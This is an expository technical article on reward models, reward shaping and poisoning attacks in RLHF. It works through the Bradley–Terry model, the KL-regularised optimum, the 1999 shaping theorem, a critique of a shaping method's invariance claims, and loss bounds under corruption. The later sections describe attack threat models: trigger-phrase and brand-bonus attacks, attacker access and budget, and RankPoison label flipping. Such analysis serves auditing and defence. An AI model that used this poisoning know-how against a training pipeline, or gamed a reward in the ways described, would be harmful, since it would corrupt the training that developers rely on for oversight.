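# How corruption of a reward model affects policies trained with reward shaping

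## Reward models, reward shaping and corruption

Developers of language models usually finish training with reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, a reward model scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. The reward model replaces human graders, who are too slow and costly to score every response.

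Reward shaping means deliberately changing the reward model's score, mostly to make learning faster or steadier, and some shaping methods are proven to leave the best policy unchanged. Corruption of the reward model means that someone tampers with the scores for their own ends, for instance by adding false preferences to the data the reward model learns from. Both can occur in the same training pipeline, and the classical proofs do not cover that case.

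### From preferences to scores

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. In the last step, the team used the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the language model to score well with the reward model on 31,000 prompts without human labels. That step included no human judgement that could correct a fault in the reward model. A team can collect fresh comparisons on the newer model's outputs, but most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement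 learning.

People are inconsistent when they put a number on a single answer. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, this is why labellers see two outputs side by side and say which is better. The reward model has to turn those choices back into numbers. It is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one score, R(x, y), and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 as the simple and common way to connect scores with choices:

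P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / [exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))]

Training raises the probability that this formula gives to the labellers' choices. A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeller picks the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. The scores have no natural zero, because these probabilities depend only on the gap and adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change them.

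### The KL penalty and the policy it produces

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, π, which gives each possible response a probability. Training does not simply look for the policy with the highest average score. It maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. One reason for the penalty is fluency. Another, which *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives, is that the policy should keep producing text like the text in the reward model's training data, because the scores are less trustworthy elsewhere.

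This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(R/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the results sum to one. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a model has only two possible responses to a political prompt, one left-leaning and one neutral. The user prefers the neutral one, and β is 1.

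| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.9 | 1 | 2.45 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The expected reward is 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 2 = 1.23. The reward is correct here, but the trained policy still gives the worse response 77% of the time because the reference policy strongly favored that response.

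A β of 1 simplifies the arithmetic but is much larger than the values commonly used. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a coefficient of 0.05, and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. If β were 0.05 in the two-response case, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds of the neutral response by exp(20), roughly 485 million, and the left-leaning response would almost never appear. This figure comes from the formula for the optimum, which real training only approximates. Reward models also differ widely in the range of their scores, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

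Some algorithms remove that scale before they update the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and replaces each reward by its standing within the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

This is group normalisation, and Aᵢ is the advantage of response i. Suppose a group of eight contains six left-leaning responses with reward 1 and two neutral ones with reward 2. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each left-leaning response gets −0.58 and each neutral one +1.73. Rewards of 10 and 20 would give the same advantages. The advantages depend only on the order and relative spacing of the rewards and on the make-up of the group. A rare response with a high reward, for example, gets a larger advantage than a common one would.

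### Why designers shape rewards

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. If the dog gets a treat only when it fetches them, it may never get one, so the trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Learning algorithms have the same problem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the reward in many tasks is sparse, arrives late, or covers a whole sequence of decisions without marking which of them were good. A reward model's score is an example of the last kind, because it is a single number for a response that may run to hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

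Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a complaint specific to language models, that a general-purpose reward model gives nearly identical scores to responses of subtly different quality. Chu's method, MeRLa, trains a small extra network on 64 auxiliary tasks, freezes it, and then adds its output to the base reward:

R̂(x, y) = R_base(x, y) + α · Φ(x, y)

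The policy trains on the shaped reward R̂, which combines the base reward model R_base with a shaping term Φ(x, y) of strength α (0.3 in Chu's experiments). Chu reports that a policy trained on this reward, using GRPO in groups of eight, reached a win rate of 90.8% on the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 84.3% for GRPO without the shaping term. Both runs used the same reward-model checkpoint, so the gain comes from the shaping rather than from a better base reward model.

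Added rewards can also keep an agent from learning the intended task. In the standard example, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts that the agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on every lap.

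### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that rules out such loops. Their setting is a Markov decision process: an agent in a state s takes an action a, lands in a new state s′ and receives a reward, and later rewards count for less by a discount factor γ per step. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. Then add to each step's reward

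F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With this addition, every policy that was optimal before is optimal afterwards, and the other way round.

The reason is a cancellation, which three steps are enough to show. Let the agent pass from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. The discounted sum of the three bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel because each is added once and subtracted once at the same discount. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a route passes through states with potentials 2, 5, 1 and 0. The bonuses are 2.5, −4.1 and −1, which sum to −2 after discounting. Another route between the same start and end, through states with potentials 0 and 10, gives bonuses of −2, 9 and −10, which also sum to −2 after discounting. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the discounted total is always −Φ(s₀), which the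 agent cannot influence. An agent that rides a bicycle in a circle therefore loses on the way back the bonus it gained on the way out.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) state in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same constant. It therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies, including the ranking among mediocre ones, which matters because training seldom reaches the optimum. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or positive rescaling can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the designer has further knowledge of the environment.

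For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Chu builds the shaping term from potentials on these partial responses and claims policy invariance based on the 1999 theorem. The potential is written as lowercase φ because Φ denotes the whole shaping term in that paper.

The theorem does not include a KL penalty, but the formula for the optimum extends its result to that case. If shaping adds the same amount c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt, each weight is multiplied by exp(c(x)/β), and dividing by Z(x) cancels this factor. In the two-response case, rewards of 6 and 7 give the same probabilities, 0.77 and 0.23, as rewards of 1 and 2.

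### Adding to a score and transforming it

The literature on language models also uses "reward shaping" to mean replacing the learned reward with a transformed version instead of adding a bonus to it, and the theorem does not cover this. Wang and colleagues give every response below a threshold for its prompt a reward of 0 and every response above it a fixed maximum B. Others pass the learned reward through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends, so that no response can earn an extreme reward.

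Such a transformation is often intended to change the resulting policy. In the political example, Wang and colleagues replace the rewards 1 and 2 with 0 and 3. The neutral response still ranks first, but its probability rises from 0.23 to 0.69, and the user's expected reward, measured on the original scale, rises from 1.23 to 1.69. With a KL penalty, a transformation that preserves the order of the responses can therefore still change the policy substantially. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) accordingly treats potential shaping and monotonic (order-preserving) transformations as separate classes of change.

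Bahrpeyma distinguishes methods that add a term to the original reward from methods that replace it. The invariance theorems apply directly to an added term if it has the right form. For a replacement, invariance is undefined until someone proves a link between it and the original reward. An added term can also fail to preserve the optimal policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model writes a dense reward function for an agent, do not use the potential form, and that bad output from the language model can therefore change the optimal policy.

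### Error and corruption

Behind all of these scores stands the one the designers would like to have, the true reward R*: what a response would get if somebody judged it by what they actually want. Nobody can compute R* at scale, and the base reward model misses it by some honest error e:

R_base(x, y) = R*(x, y) + e(x, y)

Liu and colleagues list limited data, human bias, modelling mistakes, and differences between the training data and later situations as the usual causes of reward model error. Such errors can already do harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, so a learned reward normally leaves some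 room for exploitation.

Corruption, δ, is the further change that an attacker makes, so that the policy trains on R_base + δ. It enters the formulas exactly as e does, and a policy responds to both in the same way. But e is unintended and tends to shrink with more or better data, while an attacker chooses δ and can concentrate it on one topic or trigger phrase. Scores on ordinary prompts can then stay almost unchanged, so a routine accuracy check would reveal little. The attacker need not be an outsider. According to Wang and colleagues, Buening and colleagues showed in 2025 that labellers have an incentive to misstate their preferences strategically under existing forms of RLHF.

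In the 1999 setting, the base reward was the task's own reward, so proving that shaping preserved its optimal policies also proved that shaping was safe. In RLHF, the base reward is a learned stand-in, so a shaping guarantee relates two training rewards, the base and the shaped one, neither of which is R*. No published experiment appears to have compared training with and without shaping on a poisoned base reward model, so the combined effect has to be worked out from the formulas and from experiments on each part alone. If an attacker may control the base reward, what does a guarantee that shaping preserves its optimal policies still protect?

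## Establish what the guarantee promises and whether its condition holds

Theorems about reward shaping usually guarantee that shaping leaves the base reward's best policy unchanged, provided the shaping term has a certain form. A paper can cite such a theorem for a method that doesn't meet this condition. Chu's MeRLa, which adds the output of a small learned network to the base reward, is a useful case because Chu both states such a theorem and reports how closely the network meets its condition.

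### MeRLa's theorem and its bound

MeRLa's shaped reward is R̂ = R_base + αΦ. A two-layer network with fewer than a million parameters computes Φ, a single number for the whole response, from embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) of the prompt and the finished response. The embeddings come from a frozen copy of the reference policy, so a given response keeps the same Φ throughout training. When Chu took the embeddings from the policy being trained instead, the variance of Φ over 1,000 training steps rose from 0.002 to 0.087, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 90.8% to 87.1%.

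Nothing about such a network makes it policy-invariant. Chu therefore trains it to approximate a sum of potential differences over the tokens of the response:

Φ(x, y) = Σₜ [γφ(x, y≤t) − φ(x, y<t)]

The first term uses the potential φ of the partial response after token t, and the second uses the potential before token t. A penalty called the conservation loss pushes the network towards this form. It is the average squared distance between the network's output and the nearest sum of potential differences.

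In Theorem 1, Chu states that if Φ has exactly this form, R̂ and R_base have the same optimal policy for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The proof sketch uses the same cancellation as Ng and colleagues (1999). One formula in the theorem has the wrong sign. Chu adds the potential to the old value function, whereas Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues correctly subtract it in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). The error is harmless because a term that depends only on the current state cannot change which action is best.

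Proposition 2 deals with a network that has the form only approximately. It is MeRLa's incentive alignment bound:

change in ranking ≤ α · (conservation loss + residual)

The residual is the distance between Φ and its potential-based part. Chu does not prove the proposition. He reports that the largest change in ranking is about 0.001, which he calls negligible.

Chu lists as a limitation that the incentive alignment guarantees assume nobody has adversarially corrupted the base reward model. He does not work out what happens if someone has.

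### The same proof with a corrupted base reward

Theorem 1 holds for any base reward, because its proof never uses where R_base came from or whether it is accurate. An attacker who changes the scores by δ gives the trainer a different base reward, R_base + δ. Putting this in place of R_base gives

optimal policy under (R_base + δ + αΦ) = optimal policy under (R_base + δ)

The proof still holds when the corrupted reward is substituted for the original, but shaping then preserves the policy the attacker wanted. This result comes from that substitution, not from an experiment. It assumes that the potential function Φ is fixed, although an attack could also alter the data or base scores used to train Φ.

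For example, suppose a base reward model scores three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, and its only errors come from an attacker who can change each score by at most 0.5. The attacker lowers the scores of A and B and raises the score of C. Shaping is policy-invariant and subtracts 0.3 from every response's score.

| Response | True reward | Corrupted base reward | Corrupted and shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
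| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

After the attack, the worst response, C, ranks first both with and without shaping. The gaps between the scores are also the same in the last two columns, so the same policy maximises reward minus the KL penalty in both, and perfect shaping leaves the effect of the attack unchanged.

The effect of corruption depends on which part of the reward is corrupted. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) train simulated robots in environments that give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A small vision language model compares pairs of images and labels which is closer to the goal, and these labels train only the potential. They argue that wrong labels can therefore make learning less efficient but cannot make a worse policy optimal. The same argument would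 apply to malicious labels, provided the goal reward is sound. In RLHF, the preference labels usually train the base reward, and the theorem does not rule out that errors there make a worse policy optimal.

### The claim that shaping cannot hurt

Chu draws a stronger conclusion from Theorem 1. He writes that performance is at least as high with MeRLa as without it for every base reward, because shaping that preserves the optimal policy cannot degrade performance in expectation.

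The measurements behind this cover three base rewards. One is an ordinary reward model. Another is a process reward model, which scores the separate steps of a solution, and the last combines five reward models that each score one quality, such as honesty or fluency. Chu trained LLaMA-3-8B with GRPO on each of them, with and without MeRLa:

| Base reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, without → with | MATH accuracy, without → with |
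|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 84.3% → 90.8% | 44.5% → 53.4% |
| Process reward model | 87.1% → 91.3% | 50.2% → 55.8% |
| Five-model ensemble | 88.5% → 92.0% | 51.7% → 56.4% |

With the ordinary reward model, MeRLa also raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn dialogue, from 8.58 to 9.14, and accuracy on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, from 74.8% to 81.2%. Adding MeRLa to PPO instead of GRPO also helped, raising the AlpacaEval win rate from 78.6% to 85.2%.

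Theorem 1 does not explain these consistent gains. If two rewards have the same optimal policy, training to the optimum with either gives the same performance. A gain of 6.5 points therefore means that at least one of the two runs stopped short of the optimum, or that the two optima differ. The theorem does not cover runs that stop short of the optimum, and if the optima differ, its condition does not hold.

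Policy-invariant shaping can harm learning before the agent reaches an optimal policy. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal value of each square as the potential, seemingly the best possible guidance. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate (a Q-value) of the reward to expect from each action. It converged quickly when all estimates started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1, although the potential and the optimal policy were the same in every run.

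This experiment compares shaped runs with one another, so it does not show how an unshaped agent would have performed. But Wiewiora proved in 2003, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization*, that a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values have the potential added to them. A poor potential therefore has the same effect as poor initial Q-values, and can impair early learning in an agent that would have learned well without it. Bahrpeyma makes the general point that the invariance results identify which shaping signals are safe but do not establish that shaping helps.

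The theorem's "every base reward" includes corrupted ones. The theorem concerns the base reward, while Chu measures performance with outside judges and benchmarks. If an attacker has made a harmful policy optimal under the base reward, shaping that speeds up training makes the policy harmful sooner, and a run stopped at a fixed step can end up worse than it would have without shaping. None of the three base rewards in the table was poisoned, so the results do not test this case.

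### How much true reward the policy can lose

Proposition 2 compares the shaped reward with the base reward. For a corrupted base reward, a developer needs a comparison with R*, and a short derivation provides one. Write ρ for the residual, the part of Φ that is not policy-invariant. The invariant part adds the same amount to every response to a prompt and drops out. What remains of the training reward is

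R* + u, where u = e + δ + αρ

The maximum norm ‖·‖ of a term is its largest absolute value over all prompts and responses. The absolute value of u is therefore at most U = ‖e‖ + ‖δ‖ + α‖ρ‖.

Let J(π) be the regularised true objective, the expected true reward of a policy minus its KL penalty, and let Ĵ(π) be the same quantity with R* + u as the reward. For any single policy the KL penalty is the same in both, so J and Ĵ differ by at most U. Let π* be the best policy for J and π̂ the best policy for Ĵ, the one that training aims at. Then

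J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − U ≥ Ĵ(π*) − U ≥ J(π*) − 2U

The outer steps each use the fact that J and Ĵ differ by at most U. The middle step holds because π̂ is at least as good as π* under Ĵ. The loss on the regularised true objective is therefore at most

2(‖e‖ + ‖δ‖ + α‖ρ‖)

If training stops short of the optimum, the shortfall in Ĵ has to be added.

If the honest error is zero, the corruption is at most 0.5, and α and the residual have Chu's values of 0.3 and 0.003, the bound is 2(0 + 0.5 + 0.0009) = 1.0018. Shaping contributes 0.0018 of this, so the bound would be more than 500 times smaller without the attack. A corruption of 0.5 is not extreme, since Chu's base rewards had a standard deviation of 0.80 on held-out data.

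The bound gives only the maximum loss, but an attacker can come close to it. In the table of three responses, the attack moved no score by more than 0.5. If β is small enough for the policy to choose C almost every time, the true reward falls from 1.0 to 0.2, a loss of 0.8. The bound is tighter for an attacker who can only raise scores. If δ lies between 0 and 0.5, subtracting 0.25 from every score does not change the policy and leaves a corruption of at most 0.25 in either direction, so the attack adds at most 0.5 to the bound instead of 1.

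### What the reported residual measures

The figure of 0.0018 depends on 0.003 being the largest residual on any response, but this is inconsistent with Chu's own numbers. He reports a final conservation loss of 0.0034, which is an average of squared deviations. The root-mean-square deviation is therefore 0.058, or 19 times the reported residual.

If both figures describe the same responses, 0.003 cannot be the largest deviation. If it were, the average squared deviation would be at most 0.000009, but the reported loss of 0.0034 is almost 400 times that. The 0.003 may instead be the average size of the deviations, in which case some response must deviate by at least 0.0034/0.003, or about 1.13, because the average square can never exceed the largest deviation multiplied by the average one.

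Using 0.058 in the bound would raise shaping's contribution from 0.0018 to 0.035. That is still small compared with the corruption, but it also comes from an average, and an average does not limit the error on the worst response. Suppose Φ fits its potential-based part perfectly on 9,966 responses out of 10,000 and is too high by 1 on the other 34. The conservation loss is again 0.0034, and each of the 34 gets an undeserved bonus of 0.3. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score well, so responses that are rare in the sample can become common in the trained policy.

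Proposition 2's bound also has no consistent unit, because it adds a squared quantity to an unsquared one. Multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply the conservation loss by 100 and the residual by ten. A bound in units of reward is clearer. If the residual is at most ‖ρ‖, shaping can reverse the order of two responses only when their base rewards differ by less than 2α‖ρ‖. The gap would have to be under 0.0018 with a residual of 0.003, and under 0.6 with a residual of 1. Small gaps are common in this setting, and they were Chu's reason for adding Φ.

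### The potential at the end of an episode

All these figures measure the distance from Φ to a sum of potential differences, on the assumption that such a sum is policy-invariant. In tasks that end, this holds only if the potential is zero at the end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the total reward of an episode that stops in state s_N after N steps:

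shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), but its actions decide where the episode ends and therefore the value of Φ(s_N).

Grześ gives an example with two endings. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the ending with no reward gets the higher shaped reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. Removing the shaping reward from the final step would not help, because the states just before the end could have the same difference in potential. The solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends, even if that state has a nonzero potential when an episode passes through it.

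Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain that when an episode ends, no later step subtracts the potential that the last step added, so the agent keeps that potential. They note that the rule also applies to episodes cut off after a fixed number of steps. For a language model, the rule therefore covers responses that hit the length limit as well as those that end naturally.

Bahrpeyma notes that designers have to impose the rule explicitly on a learned potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026) did so by defining their potential as zero in terminal states and as the scaled output of the network everywhere else. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose doing the same for text. Their model predicts how much of a response is still to come, and they would use this prediction as the potential, with a value of zero at the token that ends the response. Chu's definition does not include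 the rule. The last term in his sum is γφ(x, y), the potential of the finished response, and in his proof sketch he treats it as independent of the policy.

A non-zero final potential can be a deliberate choice. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) note that if the only reward is for reaching a goal and the final potential is zero, all episodes that miss the goal get the same return, however close the agent came. They keep the non-zero final potential, call the resulting problem "biased", and train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the original reward and supplies the final policy. MeRLa has only one learner, so its policy keeps any bias that the shaping introduces.

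### What this means for a term that scores whole responses

The final potential matters more in text generation than in most tasks. In a maze with one exit, every successful episode ends with the same potential. A language model's state includes every token so far, so different responses end in different states, which can have different potentials.

With γ = 1, the potentials of all the partial responses cancel, and Chu's sum becomes

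Φ(x, y) = φ(x, y) − φ(x)

where φ(x) is the potential of the prompt alone. If the final potential is free, any function of the response can take this form. To represent an arbitrary function f(x, y), set the potential of each finished response to f(x, y) and the potential of the prompt to zero. A bonus for flattery would qualify, and so would a bonus for insults. The condition of Theorem 1 then excludes nothing, and its conclusion would be that no response-level bonus can ever change the optimal policy, which is plainly false.

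If the final potential is zero, the sum is −φ(x), which depends only on the prompt. The three earlier responses illustrate both cases, now with an uncorrupted base reward. Suppose α is 0.3, the prompt's potential is 1, and the final potentials in the free case are 0, 1 and 4.

| Response | Base reward | Free final potential | Shaped reward (free) | Shaped reward (zero final potential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
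| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The free potential has the form Chu requires, but it reverses the ranking even without an attack. With group normalisation, the base rewards give A, B and C advantages of +0.98, +0.39 and −1.37. The free potential changes these to −0.98, −0.39 and +1.37, so training would push the policy in the opposite direction to the base rewards.

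With the final potential set to zero, shaping lowers every reward by 0.3. The group's mean also falls by 0.3 and its spread stays the same, so the advantages are still +0.98, +0.39 and −1.37, and the shaping term has no effect on the update.

This choice arises in MeRLa because it computes one shaped reward per response and passes it to GRPO. Chu lists token-level shaping as future work. A shaping term that satisfied the corrected condition would therefore leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, and training would differ from ordinary GRPO only by chance. Chu measured a 6.5-point improvement. If the code follows the published equations, that improvement must come from differences in Φ between responses to the same prompt, and such differences can change the optimal policy.

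The training of Φ supports the same conclusion. One part of its loss rewards the network for scoring a preferred response above a rejected response to the same prompt. Any amount added to both scores cancels in that comparison, so this part can only teach the network to score the two responses differently. When Chu removed components one at a time, removing this one lowered performance by about 3.7 points. He also remarks that the residual bias appears to be beneficial in practice, which is hard to reconcile with a residual too small to matter.

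The conservation loss does not measure these differences. If the final potential can take any value, then for any network some φ reproduces it exactly, and the smallest possible loss is zero. The reported 0.0034 must then come from the limited family of potentials that Chu fitted, or from an imperfect fit, so it does not indicate the distance from policy invariance.

A developer can measure the relevant residual by sampling many responses to one prompt and comparing their values of Φ. Adding the same amount to every value does not matter, so the residual is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. In the free case above, Φ is −1, 0 and 3, so the residual is 2. Shaping then adds 2 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.2 to the bound on the loss, more than the 1.0 from a corruption of 0.5.

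Chu does not report this spread, but his data hint at its possible size. On 2,000 held-out pairs of responses, the standard deviation of the rewards fell from 0.80 before shaping to 0.35 after it. Adding a term cannot lower a standard deviation by more than the term's own standard deviation. If both figures are on the same scale, the standard deviation must therefore be at least 0.45 for αΦ and at least 1.5 for Φ. Some of that variation may be between prompts, where it is harmless, but the published figures do not separate it from variation between responses to the same prompt.

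### When token-level delivery still helps

A shaping term with a zero final potential can still be useful if the algorithm receives it token by token. For example, suppose a response has three tokens, with γ = 1 and a potential of 1 for the prompt, 3 after the first token, 2 after the second and 0 at the end. The shaping rewards for the three tokens are +2, −1 and −2. They sum to −1, as they would for any other response to this prompt, but the first token gets immediate credit for improving the partial response.

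Zhang and colleagues describe this as redistributing information over the decisions within a response, which may help the algorithm assign credit to the right tokens. They state that the final objective stays the same provided that the potential stays fixed during training and the task reward and the shaping term use the same discount factor. They ran no reinforcement learning with their method, so the benefit for language models is a hypothesis in their paper.

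Whether the algorithm can use this information depends on how it assigns credit. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come from each partial response. If V is the critic's prediction and r the reward for a token, PPO computes from each step

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Adding a potential-based reward makes the TD error r + γ[V(s′) + φ(s′)] − [V(s) + φ(s)], the same as in an unshaped run whose critic predicts V + φ. This matches Wiewiora's result for Q-learning. Shaping therefore helps most early in training, when the critic is still poor, and only if φ is a good forecast of the reward to come. Once the critic has learned the shaped task exactly, its predictions are lower by φ than they would be in the unshaped task, so the potential cancels out of the TD error.

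GRPO has no critic. In its usual form, it sums the rewards for a response, normalises the total within the group and gives every token the same advantage. The three shaping rewards would together add −1 to the total, and normalisation would remove it. A developer who wants the benefit of potential-based shaping therefore needs an algorithm that can assign different credit to different tokens.

### What remains when the discount factor is below 1

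Chu states Theorem 1 for values of γ strictly between 0 and 1, and his list of training settings includes no value for it. But his training objective does not discount, because it adds Φ to the score of the whole response at full weight. For a response of T tokens, with φₜ for the potential after t tokens, the sum in his definition works out as

Φ(x, y) = γφ_T − φ₀ − (1 − γ)(φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_T₋₁)

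Setting the final potential to zero removes the first term. The second term depends only on the prompt. The last term contains the potentials of all the partial responses, which no longer cancel because each is added with weight γ and subtracted with weight 1. It depends on the content and length of the response, so it can change the ranking of responses even when the final potential is zero.

The effect of length can be large. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every partial response has a potential of 2. The leftover is −0.01 × 99 × 2 = −1.98 for a response of 100 tokens and −9.98 for one of 500 tokens. Multiplied by α = 0.3, the difference means the longer response loses 2.4 more reward than the shorter one, which is three times the standard deviation of Chu's base rewards. If the potentials were negative, the sign would flip and training would favour long responses.

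In the theorem of Ng and colleagues, each step's shaping reward is also discounted according to the step's position, so the intermediate potentials cancel for any γ. This shaping is policy-invariant if the task's own reward is discounted in the same way and the final potential is zero. Ordinary RLHF gives a finished response's score the same weight whatever the response's length. This corresponds to γ = 1, which Chu's theorem excludes.

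## Specify how the reward model is corrupted

The bound on lost true reward depends on ‖δ‖, the largest change an attacker makes to any score. The examples so far used ‖δ‖ = 0.5, but an auditor has to justify the value they choose. That value depends on where the attacker enters the pipeline, what they know, how much they can change, and whether they want to affect every prompt or only prompts with a trigger.

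### Rare prompts and rare responses

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 responses. One attacker adds 0.01 to the scores of half the responses, and another adds 5 to the score of a single response. The average change is 0.005 in both cases, but the first attack adds at most 0.02 to the bound on the loss, while the second adds up to 10.

A concentrated attack can target prompts or responses. These attacks have different effects because users choose the prompts, while the policy generates the responses. If the attacker changes scores only on prompts that contain a certain phrase, the best policy on all other prompts does not change. If the attacker adds a bonus to every response that praises a certain brand, the attack can affect nearly every prompt, because nearly every prompt has a possible response that praises the brand. Reinforcement learning can make such responses common even if the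 reference policy produced them only once in 1,000 times.

The derivation of the bound also works for one prompt at a time, because the objective is an average over prompts. As with the shaping residual, what counts is half the range of δ on each prompt:

d(x) = ½ [max_y δ(x, y) − min_y δ(x, y)]

If there is no honest error and no shaping residual, the average loss is at most 2 · E[d(x)]. If a trigger phrase appears in 1% of prompts and the attacker moves scores on those prompts by up to 5 in either direction, the limit on the average loss is 0.1, but the limit on a triggered prompt is 10. A bonus of 5 for praising a brand gives a d(x) of 2.5 on every prompt where the policy could praise it, so the limit on the average loss is 5.

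These limits come from the formulas and assume that the policy can treat each prompt separately. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so an effect on triggered prompts can spread to other prompts. The average also doesn't account for a user who types the trigger on purpose.

### Access, knowledge and budget

An annotator may only be able to choose which of two responses wins. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as arguably the most realistic threat. Someone who contributes to a public preference dataset can also write the prompts and responses. The operator of a training platform can edit the whole dataset once the developer hands it over, and the supplier of a finished reward model can change its weights without any false data. Even if every annotator is honest, the model being trained can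 skew the preference data when they consist of its own responses.

Knowing the dataset or the training settings helps an attacker choose which comparisons to change. Theoretical analyses usually assume an attacker who sees the whole labelled dataset. In the experiments, some attackers know nothing about the training settings, while the platform operator controls every setting.

Researchers usually state the attacker's budget as a share of the comparisons. A share is more informative than a count because the number of false pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the original dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) credits this result to Nika and colleagues (2025).

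### Flipped labels

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on language models in which the attacker could only flip labels. The attacker's goal was to make a model write longer answers, which cost more where providers charge by the token, without making it noticeably less safe. The researchers flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a public dataset, trained a reward model on the result and used PPO to train LLaMA-7B against it. Their method, RankPoison, uses a clean reward model to find flips that favour length but do little damage to the safety judgements. For comparison, they also flipped 5% at random among the pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

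| | Clean data | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the longer answer | 41.52% | 46.06% | 50.17% |
| Reward model prefers the safer answer | 69.92% | 69.86% | 68.95% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 63.10 | 73.51 | 85.63 |
| Harmful answers from the policy | 7.41% | 13.65% | 9.90% |

The corruption here is broad and small. The poisoned reward model lost its tendency to favour shorter answers, but it still preferred the longer one only half the time, and its safety accuracy fell by one point. Even so, the policy's answers grew 36% longer. The random flips should worry an auditor more, because they left safety accuracy almost unchanged while the share of harmful answers nearly doubled.

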